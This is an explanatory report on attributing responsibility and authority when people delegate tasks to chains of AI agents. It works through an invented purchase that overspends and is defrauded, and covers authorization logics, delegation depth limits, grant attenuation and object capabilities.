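# Attributing responsibility when people delegate to chains of AI agents

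## Delegation, authority and responsibility: the terms and one example

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or making payments. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. People give agents tasks and some authority, such as a budget or access to an account, and many agents now hand parts of a task to other agents. When an agent several steps away from the person does harm, it can be hard to decide who is responsible. Computer security, philosophy, law and the study of organisations can all help answer this question, but they use the same words (principal, agent, responsibility) to mean different things.

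### What an agent is, and why agents use other agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems driven by a language model that work in repeated cycles of reasoning, planning and acting. Each agent has a history *h*, which at first contains only the task specification. The agent uses a decision function π to choose an action based on its history, α = π(*h*), receives an observation *o* from the environment, and adds the pair (α, *o*) to its history before choosing again. Actions are calls to tools, which are functions outside the model such as a web search, a database query or a payment. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent therefore starts with a history written by the first. It has only the parts of the original request that the first agent included, plus whatever its tools later return.

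Developers call an agent of this kind a sub-agent. It has its own instructions, tools and context window (the text a model can take in at once), and a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, assigns its work. *Building agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends sub-agents in three situations: when a single agent performs measurably worse because its context has filled up, when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts that nobody needs afterwards, and when one agent struggles to pick the right tool or has conflicting instructions. The guide also lists modular permissions as an advantage, since developers can give each sub-agent only the access its task requires.

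Whether dividing work among several agents improves results depends on the task. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations with equal computing budgets. Compared with a single agent, results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which can be split into separate parts, to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next. By their measure, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the results before combining them. These experiments used models from 2025, and research reviewed in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) suggests that the benefit of several agents over one shrinks as models improve. In comparisons across several enterprise deployments, Anthropic found that a single agent with loadable skills frequently did better than a design with sub-agents, often at lower cost. It thought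 too many firms had copied their organisation charts by giving every team a sub-agent.

For large jobs that can be divided, the trend is towards more agents. *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), a news item on the Chinese site DoNews, describes a test that Anthropic ran to demonstrate a new product feature, which lets customers run up to 1,000 agents at once. The company hid 70 bugs in a codebase of 116,000 lines. A single agent found between 14 and 27 bugs per run, while a workflow of many agents consistently found 66. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The researchers told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, told the helpers to expect work from the lead, and gave no further guidance on how to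 organise. A year earlier, Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, had limited their legal analysis to systems of up to tens of agents because they did not expect systems of a hundred or more to become practical any time soon.

### Five layers and one purchase

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, sorts the parties in a system of AI agents into five layers. Layer 0 is the human user, whose request starts the work and whose authority limits it. Layer 1 is the operator or deployer, the organisation that configures the agent, chooses models and tools, sets policy and supplies credentials. Layer 2 is the orchestrator, which interprets the request, breaks it up and calls on others. Layer 3 contains the sub-agents, and layer 4 contains the tool endpoints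 that carry out final operations, such as databases, mailboxes and payment services. Authority flows in the order of the numbers, though not along a fixed path, since delegation can branch, merge or run between equals.

The following invented purchase involves all five layers. Alice, the purchasing manager at firm F, lets O, an orchestrator that F deploys, spend up to $5,000 in total with approved suppliers until Friday. O runs on a model from vendor M. O passes the job to three buying agents run by another company, G, and gives each a limit of $5,000. Each agent pays $4,500 through a payment service to an approved supplier whose bank details a fraudster has altered, and F loses $13,500.

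Alice's permission to O is a *grant*, a stated piece of authority that specifies which actions the holder may take, on which resources, within what limits and until when, and whether the holder may pass it on. It is the *root grant* because it is the first in the series. The parties the authority passed through, from Alice to the buying agents, form a *delegation chain*, and each delegation from one party to the next is a *hop*. Each of the three limits on its own satisfies *attenuation*, the rule that a delegated grant may never be wider than the delegator's own. Each payment is under $5,000 and goes to a supplier on the list, but together the payments exceed the total Alice allowed by $8,500.

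The overspending and the fraud could each have happened without the other. If the three limits had added up to $5,000, the fraud could have cost F no more than that. If the bank details had been correct, F would still have overspent by $8,500, but the money would have gone to real suppliers.

Surapani and colleagues point out that context may shrink, change or disappear at each hop in a chain. An orchestrator summarises the user's task and gives a sub-agent a partial description, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The system can authenticate the resulting action, but the action is no longer connected to what the user originally allowed. Context was lost in this way in the purchase that overspent, where O did not pass on the words "in total".

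Most of the parties fit the five layers easily: Alice is at layer 0, F at layer 1, O at layer 2, the buying agents at layer 3, and the payment service at layer 4. G is harder to place because it runs the buying agents much as F runs O, so the chain crosses from one organisation into another halfway down. M has no layer because it supplied a model and granted nobody any authority. Gabison and Xian, who are interested in liability, map the market instead. Their map has a place for both M and G because it distinguishes companies that provide models from companies that provide agents built on them.

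The fraudster has no layer either. Surapani and colleagues separate the delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. The fraudster is not in the delegation graph because nobody granted them any authority. The false account number arrived as data, and agents that had been granted authority acted on it.

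### Five things that delegation can move

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating involves more than dividing up a task. They define intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, clarifies intent and establishes trust between the parties. Either party can be a human or an AI system. The definition also allows for open-ended jobs, in which the receiving agent may break up the goal and delegate in turn, as O did.

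This is a description of delegation done well, with everything travelling together. In Alice's purchase the parts come to rest in different places.

| What can move | What it means | Where it lies once the buying agents start work |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The work itself | With the three buying agents |
| The permission | Authority to act, here to spend | $5,000 with O, and another $5,000 with each buying agent |
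| The duty to perform | An obligation to see the work done properly | With Alice, towards her employer; with G, if it agreed with F to do the buying |
| The duty to explain | An obligation to give an account of what happened | With Alice, towards F's management; with G, as far as its agreement with F requires |
| The exposure to liability | The risk of having to compensate someone or bear a penalty | Possibly with F, G, M or the payment service, depending on contracts and law |

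The task and the permission passed down the chain to software. The other three stayed with people and companies, since a program has no money and cannot make a promise that a court would enforce. Gabison and Xian note that an agency relationship requires both sides to agree to it, which current language-model agents cannot genuinely do, and that attempts to treat an AI system as a legal entity have failed so far. So Alice still owes an explanation for work that she neither did nor watched. M never had the task, the permission or any duty to F's purchasing department, but it may still face a claim if its model is defective. Gabison and Xian describe several grounds for holding the person who delegates, the software provider and the platform on which agents operate liable, and more than one may apply to the same loss.

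Tomašev and colleagues want liability to follow the chain of contracts. If A delegates to B and B to C, and C's work causes A a loss, A holds B liable under their agreement, and B then seeks compensation from C. They add that an agent cannot excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. Like ordinary subcontracting, the scheme works where every link is a contract between parties that can pay. The link between O and a buying agent is a message from one program to another, so the scheme applies only if F and G have an underlying agreement that covers what the programs did.

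They also see a danger in long chains. A user cannot reasonably audit an agent many steps away, and the distance between the user's original intention and the final act may create what they call an accountability vacuum. They propose a "liability firebreak", a contractual point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. With a firebreak at the hop from O to the buying agents, either G would have been liable for all three payments, if "agent" here means the company behind it, or O would have had to ask Alice for renewed authority before any money moved.

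Someone can owe an explanation without being able to give it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* advertises a console in which customers can trace which agent did what, in what order and why. With such a trace, Alice could show that O issued three limits of $5,000. If the buying agents keep their records on G's systems, she would need G's cooperation to show why they trusted the altered bank details.

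### Two meanings of "principal"

In computer security, a principal is any person, program, key or machine that can make a statement or a request. Surapani and colleagues apply the term to every entity whose authority, identity, policy obligations or accountability matters when an agent calls a tool. Alice, F, O, the buying agents and the payment service are all principals in this sense.

In law and economics, the principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Gabison and Xian use the word this way, for the human or company that delegates a task. Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when the agent has its own aims or knows things the principal doesn't. In the example, the legal principal is F. Alice gives the instructions, but she is an employee spending F's money for F's purposes, so in the legal sense she is an agent.

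An engineer might well call O the buying agents' principal, because O is a security principal and passes authority to them. A lawyer would most likely reject that description, because the buying agents do not buy anything for O's benefit and O cannot own what they buy. Where the context leaves any doubt, the terms "security principal" and "legal principal" distinguish the two meanings.

### Responsibility before and after the loss

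"Responsibility" is ambiguous too. A party's *forward-looking* responsibility is a duty to bring about some outcome. *Backward-looking* responsibility is a ground for blame once an outcome has occurred. Before the payments, Alice had a forward-looking responsibility to keep F's purchases within budget, and G may have had one to see that its agents paid the right accounts. These duties do not settle who is to blame for the loss. Someone can fail to bring about the required outcome and deserve no blame, for example because the forged bank details would have passed any reasonable check. Blame can also fall on someone with no job in the chain, such as the fraudster. If nobody can find the fraudster, the dispute is among the other parties.

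*Accountability* means being identifiable as the author of an act or decision and being obliged to explain it. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. A party can be accountable or liable without being at fault.

F therefore has four questions about its $13,500, and each needs different evidence. The first is whether each payment was authorised, given that each stayed within the limit of the agent that made it but the three together exceeded Alice's. The grants are relevant to this. The second is who F can show made the payments, which might be a particular agent, the company that runs it, or only whoever held a certain key. To show this, F needs records that others will accept. The third is who was responsible for the loss, which depends on what each party had undertaken to do, what it knew and what it could have prevented. The fourth is whether F has to bear the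 loss itself or can recover the money from someone else, which depends on contracts and law.

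## The logic of acting on another's behalf

Before the payment service in Alice's purchase moves any money, it must check that the request carries enough authority. The service is the *enforcement point*, where a program checks a request against the grant behind it before the request takes effect. The request comes from a buying agent two hops away from Alice, and the service has to work out whether to treat it like a message from her. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have built formal logics for this kind of reasoning, so that a program can carry it out and other people can check the result.

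### Says, controls, speaks for

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) proposed a logic that much later work extends or disputes. Its typical case is a user who logs into a workstation, which then requests the user's files from a file server. The server has to determine who is making the request and whom to trust.

The basic formula is *A says s*, where A is a security principal and s is a statement. The statement may be a fact ("this key belongs to O") or a command ("pay $4,500 to this account"), and the logic handles both the same way. A key K says s when K verifies the signature on a message that contains s. The service starts from these statements because signed messages are its only evidence.

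*A controls s* is short for (A says s) ⊃ s, where ⊃ means "if … then". It expresses a service's trust in A about s. If A says s, the service accepts s, and obeys it if it is a command. An access control list, which sets out whom a service will obey on a given command, is a list of such formulas.

*A speaks for B*, or A ⇒ B, means that whenever A says something, B says it too. A is the more powerful of the two, because a service that trusts B on some statement and accepts that A speaks for B will also trust A on that statement. The relation is commonly used to tie a key to a name. Once the service accepts that a key speaks for Alice, it treats a message under that key as a message from Alice. Group membership works the same way. If Alice speaks for F's purchasing group, she can do whatever the group can do. *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, describes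 a working system built on this theory, which reasons about a party's authority by deducing which other principals it can speak for.

In authorization logic, a person or program can "say" something without ever stating it. Hirsch and Clarkson (2013), in *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic*, give the example of a guard program that lets a job through to a printer only if the print server says so. Once the server declares that a user speaks for it, whenever the user says "print", the server says "print" too, even though it has never looked at the job. By the same rule, if a program speaks for Alice, "Alice says pay" can be true in the logic even when Alice doesn't know about the payment.

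In the logic, a principal also says everything that follows from what it says. Howell and Kotz (1999), in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, explain the standard semantics with a shopper in a grocery store who can see that the bananas are yellow but cannot see whether the pork is fresh. She therefore considers two states of the world possible, one in which the pork is fresh and one in which it is not, and she believes whatever holds in both. Likewise, A says s when s holds in every state that A considers possible. A principal that contradicts itself considers no state possible, so by this definition it says everything, including every command. The decision procedure in the 1993 paper avoids this problem because the requester must present each request explicitly and the service never infers one from other statements.

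### Quoting someone and acting for someone

The simplest way for Alice to delegate would be to state that O speaks for her. O could then do anything she can do, and a service relying on this rule would have no reason to treat O's requests differently from hers. Abadi and colleagues wanted a form of delegation that identifies both Alice and O, which they built from quotation.

*B quoting A*, written B|A, says s when B says that A says s. Suppose O signs the message "Alice says pay". The service checks that the key belongs to O and concludes that (O|Alice) says pay. O could produce the same message whether Alice had approved the purchase, had refused it, or did not exist. The service could still put O|Alice on its access list and pay, but it would then rely entirely on O's honesty, which Abadi and colleagues thought unsatisfactory as a general scheme.

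*B for A* also requires A's consent. Alice signs a certificate stating that O is her delegate, or in the notation of the calculus, "O serves Alice". O later sends the service this certificate and its own signed message that Alice says pay. If the service trusts Alice to choose her delegates, it can conclude that (O for Alice) says pay without anyone contacting Alice again. The service must adopt that trust as a separate assumption. The calculus has no general rule letting everyone choose who speaks for them, because such a rule would let any member of a group admit new members.

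A thought experiment shows how to define "for" in terms of quotation. Imagine a delegation server, D, whose only function is to certify delegations. When Alice delegates to O, she tells D to back O whenever O says that she says something. In symbols this is O|Alice ⇒ D|Alice: whatever O says in Alice's name, D says in her name too. A conjunction of principals, A ∧ B, says s only when A and B both say it. O and D together, quoting Alice, can therefore represent O acting with a delegation:

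B for A = (B ∧ D)|A

O can supply its own half at any time by quoting Alice, but D's half requires a delegation. Nobody has to build D, because Alice's certificate already yields the formula O|Alice ⇒ D|Alice. Keeping D imaginary also means there is no server to attack.

Under this definition, D's half can come from a delegation to somebody else. Suppose Alice has delegated to O but not to a program X, and both send the message "Alice says pay". O's message supplies D's half and X's message supplies the other half, X quoting Alice, so together they satisfy the definition of "X for Alice". Abadi and colleagues call this theorem somewhat surprising but accept it because it follows from two properties that they want "for" and delegation to have. It may do little harm in access control, since O had Alice's delegation and made the same request, but it is awkward for attribution because "(X for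 Alice) says pay" is now true although Alice never delegated anything to X. Finding out whether she did requires checking the certificates in the proof as well as its conclusion.

Because "for" preserves both names, an access list can depend on the pair. A file server might refuse a workstation known to be malicious, even when an honest user has logged in there. It might also let a reliable machine read files that the user may only run. Similarly, the payment service could accept O for Alice and refuse an unknown browser extension for Alice.

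### Two hops

Let P be one of the three buying agents. The table fills in the derivation for a delegate that delegates again, using the parties to the purchase.

| Step | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O serves Alice | Alice's certificate, which the service believes because it trusts her on this |
| 2 | (O quoting Alice) says (P serves (O for Alice)) | O's certificate for P |
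| 3 | (O for Alice) says (P serves (O for Alice)) | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | P serves (O for Alice) | Step 3, if the service trusts "O for Alice" to appoint a delegate |
| 5 | P says (O for Alice) says pay | P's signed request |
| 6 | (P for (O for Alice)) says pay | Steps 4 and 5 |

The service then checks its access list and pays if the list contains P for (O for Alice), or a more general entry that covers the same parties, such as any of G's agents acting for any of F's orchestrators acting for any of F's buyers.

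Alice takes part only in step 1, which does not mention P. Whether O may appoint others depends on step 4, where the payment service's policy matters as much as Alice's intention. The table also leaves out amounts. The decision procedure treats "pay" as a single symbol with no internal structure, so it omits Alice's $5,000 and the words "in total". It also omits her Friday deadline, because the calculus does not model time. For the same reason, the calculus cannot explain how the service can distinguish a new request from a copy of yesterday's. The other two buying agents can go through the same six steps, and their proofs are as valid as P's.

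The brackets in step 6 matter. Given a modest extra assumption about D, "P for (O for Alice)" implies "(P for O) for Alice", but the reverse does not hold. By definition, the first expression stands for four statements together. One of them is P|D|Alice, which means P says that D says that Alice says pay, so P is vouching for Alice's delegation to O. The second expression stands for only three statements, P|O|Alice, D|O|Alice and D|Alice. Here P only quotes O, and need not have checked that O was Alice's delegate, or even that Alice exists.

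This could matter a good deal if F and G dispute who should have noticed that Alice's limit applied to the total. Under the first form, G's agent has at least vouched for Alice's delegation to O, while under the second it has only relied on O's claim about it. But the faster decision procedure that Abadi and colleagues recommend for practical use ignores this difference. It assumes that every access list uses the weaker grouping, so the service doesn't need to check where the requester put the brackets.

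They did not think the logic could settle what a delegation means. What O can do for Alice depends on the access lists of the services that O might contact, and Alice can delegate with less care if those lists allow delegates very little. The people who write the lists, in turn, decide what to allow according to what they take a delegation to mean. Because of this circle, they concluded that "the meaning of delegation is a matter of policy or convention". All six steps can therefore be correct while F and the payment service disagree about what they mean. Alice may have meant that O could use other agents to compare prices but had to pay the winner itself. If the service's list lets any agent of G pay on behalf of any orchestrator of F, the service will still make a payment that an agent of G requests.

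### Putting limits into the logic

Much later work has tried to express more of the delegator's instructions in the formulas. In the 1993 calculus, Alice can limit a delegation by first adopting a role, such as "Alice as office buyer". But the role is only a label, and what it permits depends on each service's access list. In *Delegation Logic* (2003), Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum found "speaks for" too coarse for access control because it delegates all of a principal's authority at once, and they regarded roles as a partial remedy.

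Howell and Kotz attach the limit to the delegation itself, so that one principal speaks for another only on a stated set of matters. In their example, a user shares some of her access to a database with a colleague elsewhere, who shares part of that with a third person. With access lists alone, everyone in the chain would need the right to edit the list on the original server to add a restriction. People who lack that right instead pass on copies or passwords, or set up a program that fetches the data in their own name, and the original user then cannot audit who is using her access. With restricted delegation, every restriction along the chain limits what the last person can do. The access list becomes the first link in the chain, and an expiry date is another restriction, so the delegation could include Alice's Friday deadline.

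Ren, Acay and Myers (2025), in *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference*, also distinguish delegating confidentiality from delegating integrity. If Alice delegates her confidentiality to P, P may see everything that she can see. If she delegates her integrity to P, she trusts that nobody has maliciously modified the information that P accepts. In the paper's proofs, trusting a principal means ignoring the case in which it is the attacker. Adding a delegation may therefore remove attackers from consideration but never adds any, so at least as many programs count as secure. If F had delegated integrity to P, an analysis of F's payment system would have ruled out by assumption the event that cost F its money, P's acceptance of altered bank details.

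These refinements still leave open what it is to *have* a permission that has come down a chain. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*, supply a definition for a framework whose designers had used the notion informally. A *rooted delegation chain* is a sequence of principals that meets four conditions:

- It starts with the source of authority, such as the owner of the resource, and ends with the principal in question.
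- Each member has granted an authorisation to the next.
- Each authorisation before the last is strong enough to let its recipient grant the one that follows.
- The last authorisation is at least as strong as the permission in question.

A principal has a permission if and only if a rooted chain of authorisations connects the source of authority to that principal. The framework also requires that an authorisation stay in the system only if its issuer has permission to issue it. Suppose Alice is the source of authority for her budget. If her grant to O includes the right to delegate, then Alice, O, P is a rooted chain. If it does not, O can still pay suppliers, but O's grant to P cannot stay in the system.

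An access decision requires only that some chain exists, but attribution requires identifying which chain was used. Suppose F's finance director had separately authorised P to pay suppliers. P would then hold the same permission through two chains, and the definition would not show which one a given payment relied on. The 1993 calculus handles this case better because the request names the parties, as in P for (O for Alice).

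### Depth limits and thresholds

In Delegation Logic every delegation has a *depth*, the number of hops it may cover. If Alice delegates payments to O with depth 1, O can make payments but cannot pass the authority on. With depth 2, O can pass it on once, say to P, who can make payments but cannot effectively pass the authority on. An asterisk in place of the number allows any number of hops.

The designers of SPKI, a 1990s system of signed authorisation certificates, considered numeric limits on delegation depth but chose to offer only two options, no further delegation or unlimited delegation. They argued that nobody can predict the right depth, since a user may always need one more hop, for example to authorise a temporary key on a laptop. They also pointed out that a depth limit does not restrict how many others each party can delegate to. Li and colleagues replied that whether people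 can predict the depth depends on the application. They argued that someone who wants to allow temporary keys can set a depth of 2, which is much tighter than no limit, even though the user might use the extra hop to delegate to another person. They also saw no reason to give up control of depth because the number of delegates is difficult to control.

Alice's purchase confirms the worry about width. A depth of 2 would have kept P from handing the job to another agent, but O could still have appointed three buying agents, or thirty, all one hop away. Li and colleagues do offer some control over width, since Alice could allow delegation only to several agents jointly, who would all have to support each payment. But that arrangement doesn't add up the payments, so the three agents could still have agreed to all three payments.

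Another reason to limit depth is that trust does not automatically carry over from one person to the next. Bob may trust Carl to judge who has good credit but not to judge who else can assess credit. O may be good at splitting up a purchase but bad at choosing the agents to carry it out.

Delegation Logic also has *thresholds*, which require several parties to agree. A bank can require any two of four named people to approve a transaction. It can instead require any two cashiers, with other credentials establishing who is currently a cashier, so that staff can come and go without a change to the policy. Thresholds can also give the parties different weights. F could have used a threshold to require that two of the three buying agents confirm an account number before any of them paid. This would have caught an error by a single agent, but it would have failed if all three had read the same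 altered record. A threshold counts only how many parties agree, regardless of where they got their information. A policy that requires an accountant and a manager has a similar weakness, since one person who is both can satisfy it alone. The published version of the language lacks the features needed to prevent this.

### Why later systems use simpler logics

A logic is *decidable* if some procedure can always determine in finite time whether a given formula follows from given assumptions. The 1993 calculus is not decidable. A systematic search eventually finds every valid formula, but until it does, there is in general no way to tell whether it will ever succeed. This is a serious defect for a payment service, which has to answer within seconds. Because the search may never end, the service has to cut it off at some point, and it may then refuse a good request.

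Abadi and colleagues found that access decisions become hard to compute when conjunction and quotation are combined. Conjunction alone reduces to reasoning with simple if-then rules, and quotation alone to deciding whether a string of symbols fits a grammar, both of which computers do efficiently. With both, even the more limited problem of checking a request against an access list takes exponential time. They therefore restricted requests and lists, mainly to chains of "for" joined by "and", so that the service only has to compare the request with a list entry name by name. They proved that this comparison always gives the right answer under the standard semantics, and their prototype ran fast enough to look practical.

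Li and colleagues started from a language that was tractable to begin with. Datalog is a logic programming language made of facts and if-then rules. It has no functions that could build ever larger expressions out of smaller ones, so a finite set of facts has a finite set of consequences. Delegation Logic adds an issuer to every statement. In its notation, F could write:

F says mayPay(?X) if G says buyingAgent(?X)

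This lets any program that G certifies as a buying agent make payments, even if F does not know of the program in advance. The service can check a request in time polynomial in the number of credentials. The design was also meant to let policy writers compute everything a policy implies and compare the result with what they intended. Alice could have used such a check to find out how many agents could spend her budget. These properties required limits on what rules can express. For example, a rule can delegate to a threshold group, but its conditions cannot test whether someone else has done so.

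Cao, Thummala and colleagues (2017), in *Certificate Linking and Caching for Logical Trust*, go further and drop "speaks for" altogether. In their version of Datalog, each statement names its speaker, and a rule accepts statements only from the speakers and on the subjects it specifies. F could accept O's word on which agents to hire but not on bank details. They consider logics with "speaks for" expressive but too hard to compute with, and they recommend Datalog with "says" as a practical standard because it is the most expressive tractable option. They also report that authorisation logics have seen little practical use. The obstacle they set out to remove is that a service needs some way to find and collect all the certificates on which a proof depends, a problem that has little to do with the choice of logic.

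### Being allowed and being able

The word "authorised" can refer to two things that lawyers and philosophers distinguish: *permission*, which means that the rules allow someone to do something, and *institutional power*, which means that an institution treats the person's act as having a certain effect. When a priest pronounces a couple married, they are married in the eyes of the church, but a guest who says the same words does not marry them. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* describes how the logicians Jones and Sergot formalise institutional power: within a given institution, a certain act by a certain party counts as bringing about a certain result.

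A person can have power without permission, or permission without power. Suppose F forbids its staff to buy from companies in which they own shares, but its agreement with the bank names Alice as a signatory without any such exception. If she orders a payment to one of these companies, the payment goes through even though she has broken F's rules. She has power without permission. Now suppose F lets any employee fill in and sign a purchase order, but an order takes effect only when a manager signs it. A trainee who signs one has permission without power, because he breaks no rule but his signature alone doesn't buy anything.

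*Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* observes that computer systems generally treat a lack of permission to do something as a lack of power to do it. The 1993 calculus is much closer to a logic of power than of permission. "Alice controls pay" means that the service accepts the command when Alice says "pay". The calculus has no separate formula for a rule that forbids her to give a command that would succeed.

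The power to create permissions is distinct from the permissions themselves. An administrator at F might set the buyers' spending limits without being allowed to spend anything herself. This separation is hard to maintain in systems that grant authority to keys, because the administrator can generate a new key, assign it a limit and use it herself.

F's question about whether each payment was authorised therefore has two answers. All three were authorised in the sense of power, because the payment service carried them out. At most one was within what Alice permitted, because she had allowed O to spend $5,000 in total.

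### What a finished proof contains

If the service keeps the certificates and the derivation, F can show other people that a payment request carried certain authority. *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (Ruess and Shankar, 2023) gives the example of a consulate that examines an application and signs a digital visa. An officer at the border can verify the signature and admit the traveller without contacting the consulate. In the paper's logic, attesting to a statement does not make it true, so the officer has proof that the consulate granted a visa but no proof that the traveller's bank statements were genuine. Similarly, a proof about P's request can establish that P acted for O and that O acted for Alice, provided that the keys belonged to the parties named on them and that the service's assumptions about whom to trust were right.

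The choice of logic affects how much an investigator can learn from a proof. Many authorisation logics are constructive, which means that a proof of "a or b" has to establish one of the two. Hirsch and Clarkson repeat an argument for constructive logics from the designers of an earlier system, Nexus Authorization Logic. Suppose F allows a payment if the supplier is on its domestic list, and another rule allows it if the supplier is not on that list. A classical proof can justify the payment without establishing whether the supplier is on the list, since one of the two rules must apply. A constructive proof has to establish which one, so an investigator can later see which rule applied.

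The rules of proof can also be wrong. Hirsch and Clarkson found that the Nexus system lets people derive a formula that is invalid under their semantics. They argue that Nexus, rather than their semantics, needs correcting if people use it in distributed systems whose parts share no common view of the facts, as is the case with F, G and the payment service. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the rules of their own logic are sound.

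Even a sound proof shows little about how anyone behaved. P could have compared the account number with three independent sources or copied it from the first email it found, and the six steps would be the same. A principal "says" whatever its delegates say and whatever follows from that, so "says" does not show what anyone knew. The proof shows that O's grant was sufficient for the payment, but not that the payment depended on it. If P held the same permission through the finance director, it could have paid without O. Because "pay" is a symbol with no content, the proof is equally valid whether the $4,500 reaches the supplier or the fraudster.

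## Attenuation: passing on less authority than one holds

The proof that P acted for O, and O for Alice, has nowhere to record Alice's $5,000 limit or her Friday deadline. Many credentials put such limits in the grant itself, so that a service can check that a delegate's grant is no wider than the one it came from. This check requires an exact definition of "no wider than".

### An order on grants

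Take a grant to be a tuple, a fixed list of parts:

g = (A, R, L, T, d)

A is the set of actions the holder may take, R the set of resources it may take them on, L the most it may spend under the grant, T the time the grant expires, and d the remaining depth, or the number of further hops the holder may add. Delegation Logic also counts the hop that created the grant, so its depth is one higher. Alice's root grant to O is ({pay}, approved suppliers, $5,000, Friday, 1).

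A grant g′ is no wider than g, in symbols g′ ≤ g, when A′ ⊆ A, R′ ⊆ R, L′ ≤ L, T′ ≤ T and d′ ≤ d. A hop also uses up one unit of depth, so a delegator with depth d can pass on at most d − 1. O might offer P any of these grants, each for payments only and with no depth left:

| Suppliers | Limit | Expiry | No wider than Alice's grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approved | $5,000 | Friday | Yes |
| Two of the approved | $1,000 | Wednesday | Yes |
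| All approved | $1,000 | Saturday | No, it expires too late |
| Any supplier | $50 | Wednesday | No, a low limit does not make up for a longer list |

Grants are compared part by part, so in some pairs neither grant is wider overall. With everything else equal, a grant of $1,000 until Wednesday allows more money but less time than one of $500 until Thursday. The widest grant that lies within both is $500 until Wednesday, which mathematicians call the *meet* of the two.

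Passing on less authority can mean adding restrictions as well as removing permissions. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, let a grant include obligations, which are conditions that must hold before an action takes effect, such as a manager's approval. A delegate's grant must keep all the delegator's obligations and may add more. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, applies the same rule to forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external email. The meet of two scopes permits only the resources and actions that both scopes permit, and it forbids every combination that either scope forbids.

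The comparison also has to carry over from one hop to the next, which a sensible-looking rule can fail to do. In *NostrAgent* (2026), a design for decentralised agent identities, the verifier checks seven conditions at every hop, one of which is that the child's resources are a subset of the parent's. But an empty list of resources means "unrestricted". Suppose Alice limits O to two suppliers, O gives P an empty list, and P gives another agent a list containing only the fraudster's company. O's grant to P passes because the empty set is a subset of every set. P's grant to the other agent also passes, because P is now treated as unrestricted, and Alice's limit is lost. *NostrAgent* acknowledges this problem and guarantees end-to-end narrowing only for a grant's list of capabilities, which may never be empty.

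### Why delegation cannot amplify

The order on tuples is transitive, because "subset of" and "at most" both are. That is, if g″ ≤ g′ and g′ ≤ g, then g″ ≤ g. The central theorem about attenuation follows mostly from this property. Wei and Xiong state a version of the theorem for their richer grants under the name "Delegation cannot amplify". For the five-part tuple, the theorem is as follows.

*Theorem.* Let g₀ be a root grant. Suppose that at every hop the new grant is no wider than the delegator's, and that an enforcement point checks every act against the grant of the party performing it. Then every grant reachable from g₀ is no wider than g₀, and no holder can use its grant to act outside the limits of g₀.

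*Proof.* We prove the first claim by induction on the number of hops. With no hops, the only grant is g₀, and g₀ ≤ g₀. Now suppose that every grant n hops from the root is no wider than g₀, and let the holder of one such grant, gₙ, issue gₙ₊₁. Then gₙ₊₁ ≤ gₙ by the condition on hops and gₙ ≤ g₀ by supposition, so gₙ₊₁ ≤ g₀ by transitivity. The argument works along any path, so it also covers delegations that branch.

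For the second claim, suppose the enforcement point lets P make a payment. Then the action is in P's set A, the supplier is in P's set R, the time is before P's expiry, and P's spending, including this payment, is at most P's limit. Each part of P's grant is at least as strict as the same part of g₀, so the payment also meets every limit in g₀. ∎

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The order is transitive, which the empty list in the earlier example prevented.
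- Every hop narrows the grant or leaves it unchanged, which means that some program has to enforce this.
- Nobody can forge a grant or alter it after its issue.
- Every act passes through an enforcement point. An agent with a saved password for F's bank could go around it.
- The enforcement point can evaluate each part of the grant and reads it as the issuer did. A service that receives only the label "payments" cannot enforce a limit of $5,000.

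The proof takes a few lines, and Wei and Xiong remark that the engineering is in the assumptions. Even when all five hold, the theorem covers only authority that comes from g₀. If F's finance director has separately authorised P to pay suppliers, P can exceed Alice's limits without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also compares each grant with the root separately, so it holds in Alice's purchase despite the overspending.

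### Capabilities, macaroons and Biscuit tokens

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that designates a resource and also confers the right to use it. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), the central idea of object-capability theory is that whoever holds a capability can derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one. Suppose O holds a reference to F's payment function. O can write a small wrapper that forwards only payments of up to $1,000 to this function, and give P a reference only to the wrapper. P cannot reach the function inside. It can put a stricter wrapper around O's wrapper, but it cannot loosen O's.

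Capabilities also address the *confused deputy* problem, in which a caller induces a program with more authority than the caller has to misuse that authority. This can happen when the caller names the target and the program supplies the right to act on it. With capabilities, the caller must pass a reference that both names the target and carries the right to act on it, and it cannot pass a reference it does not have.

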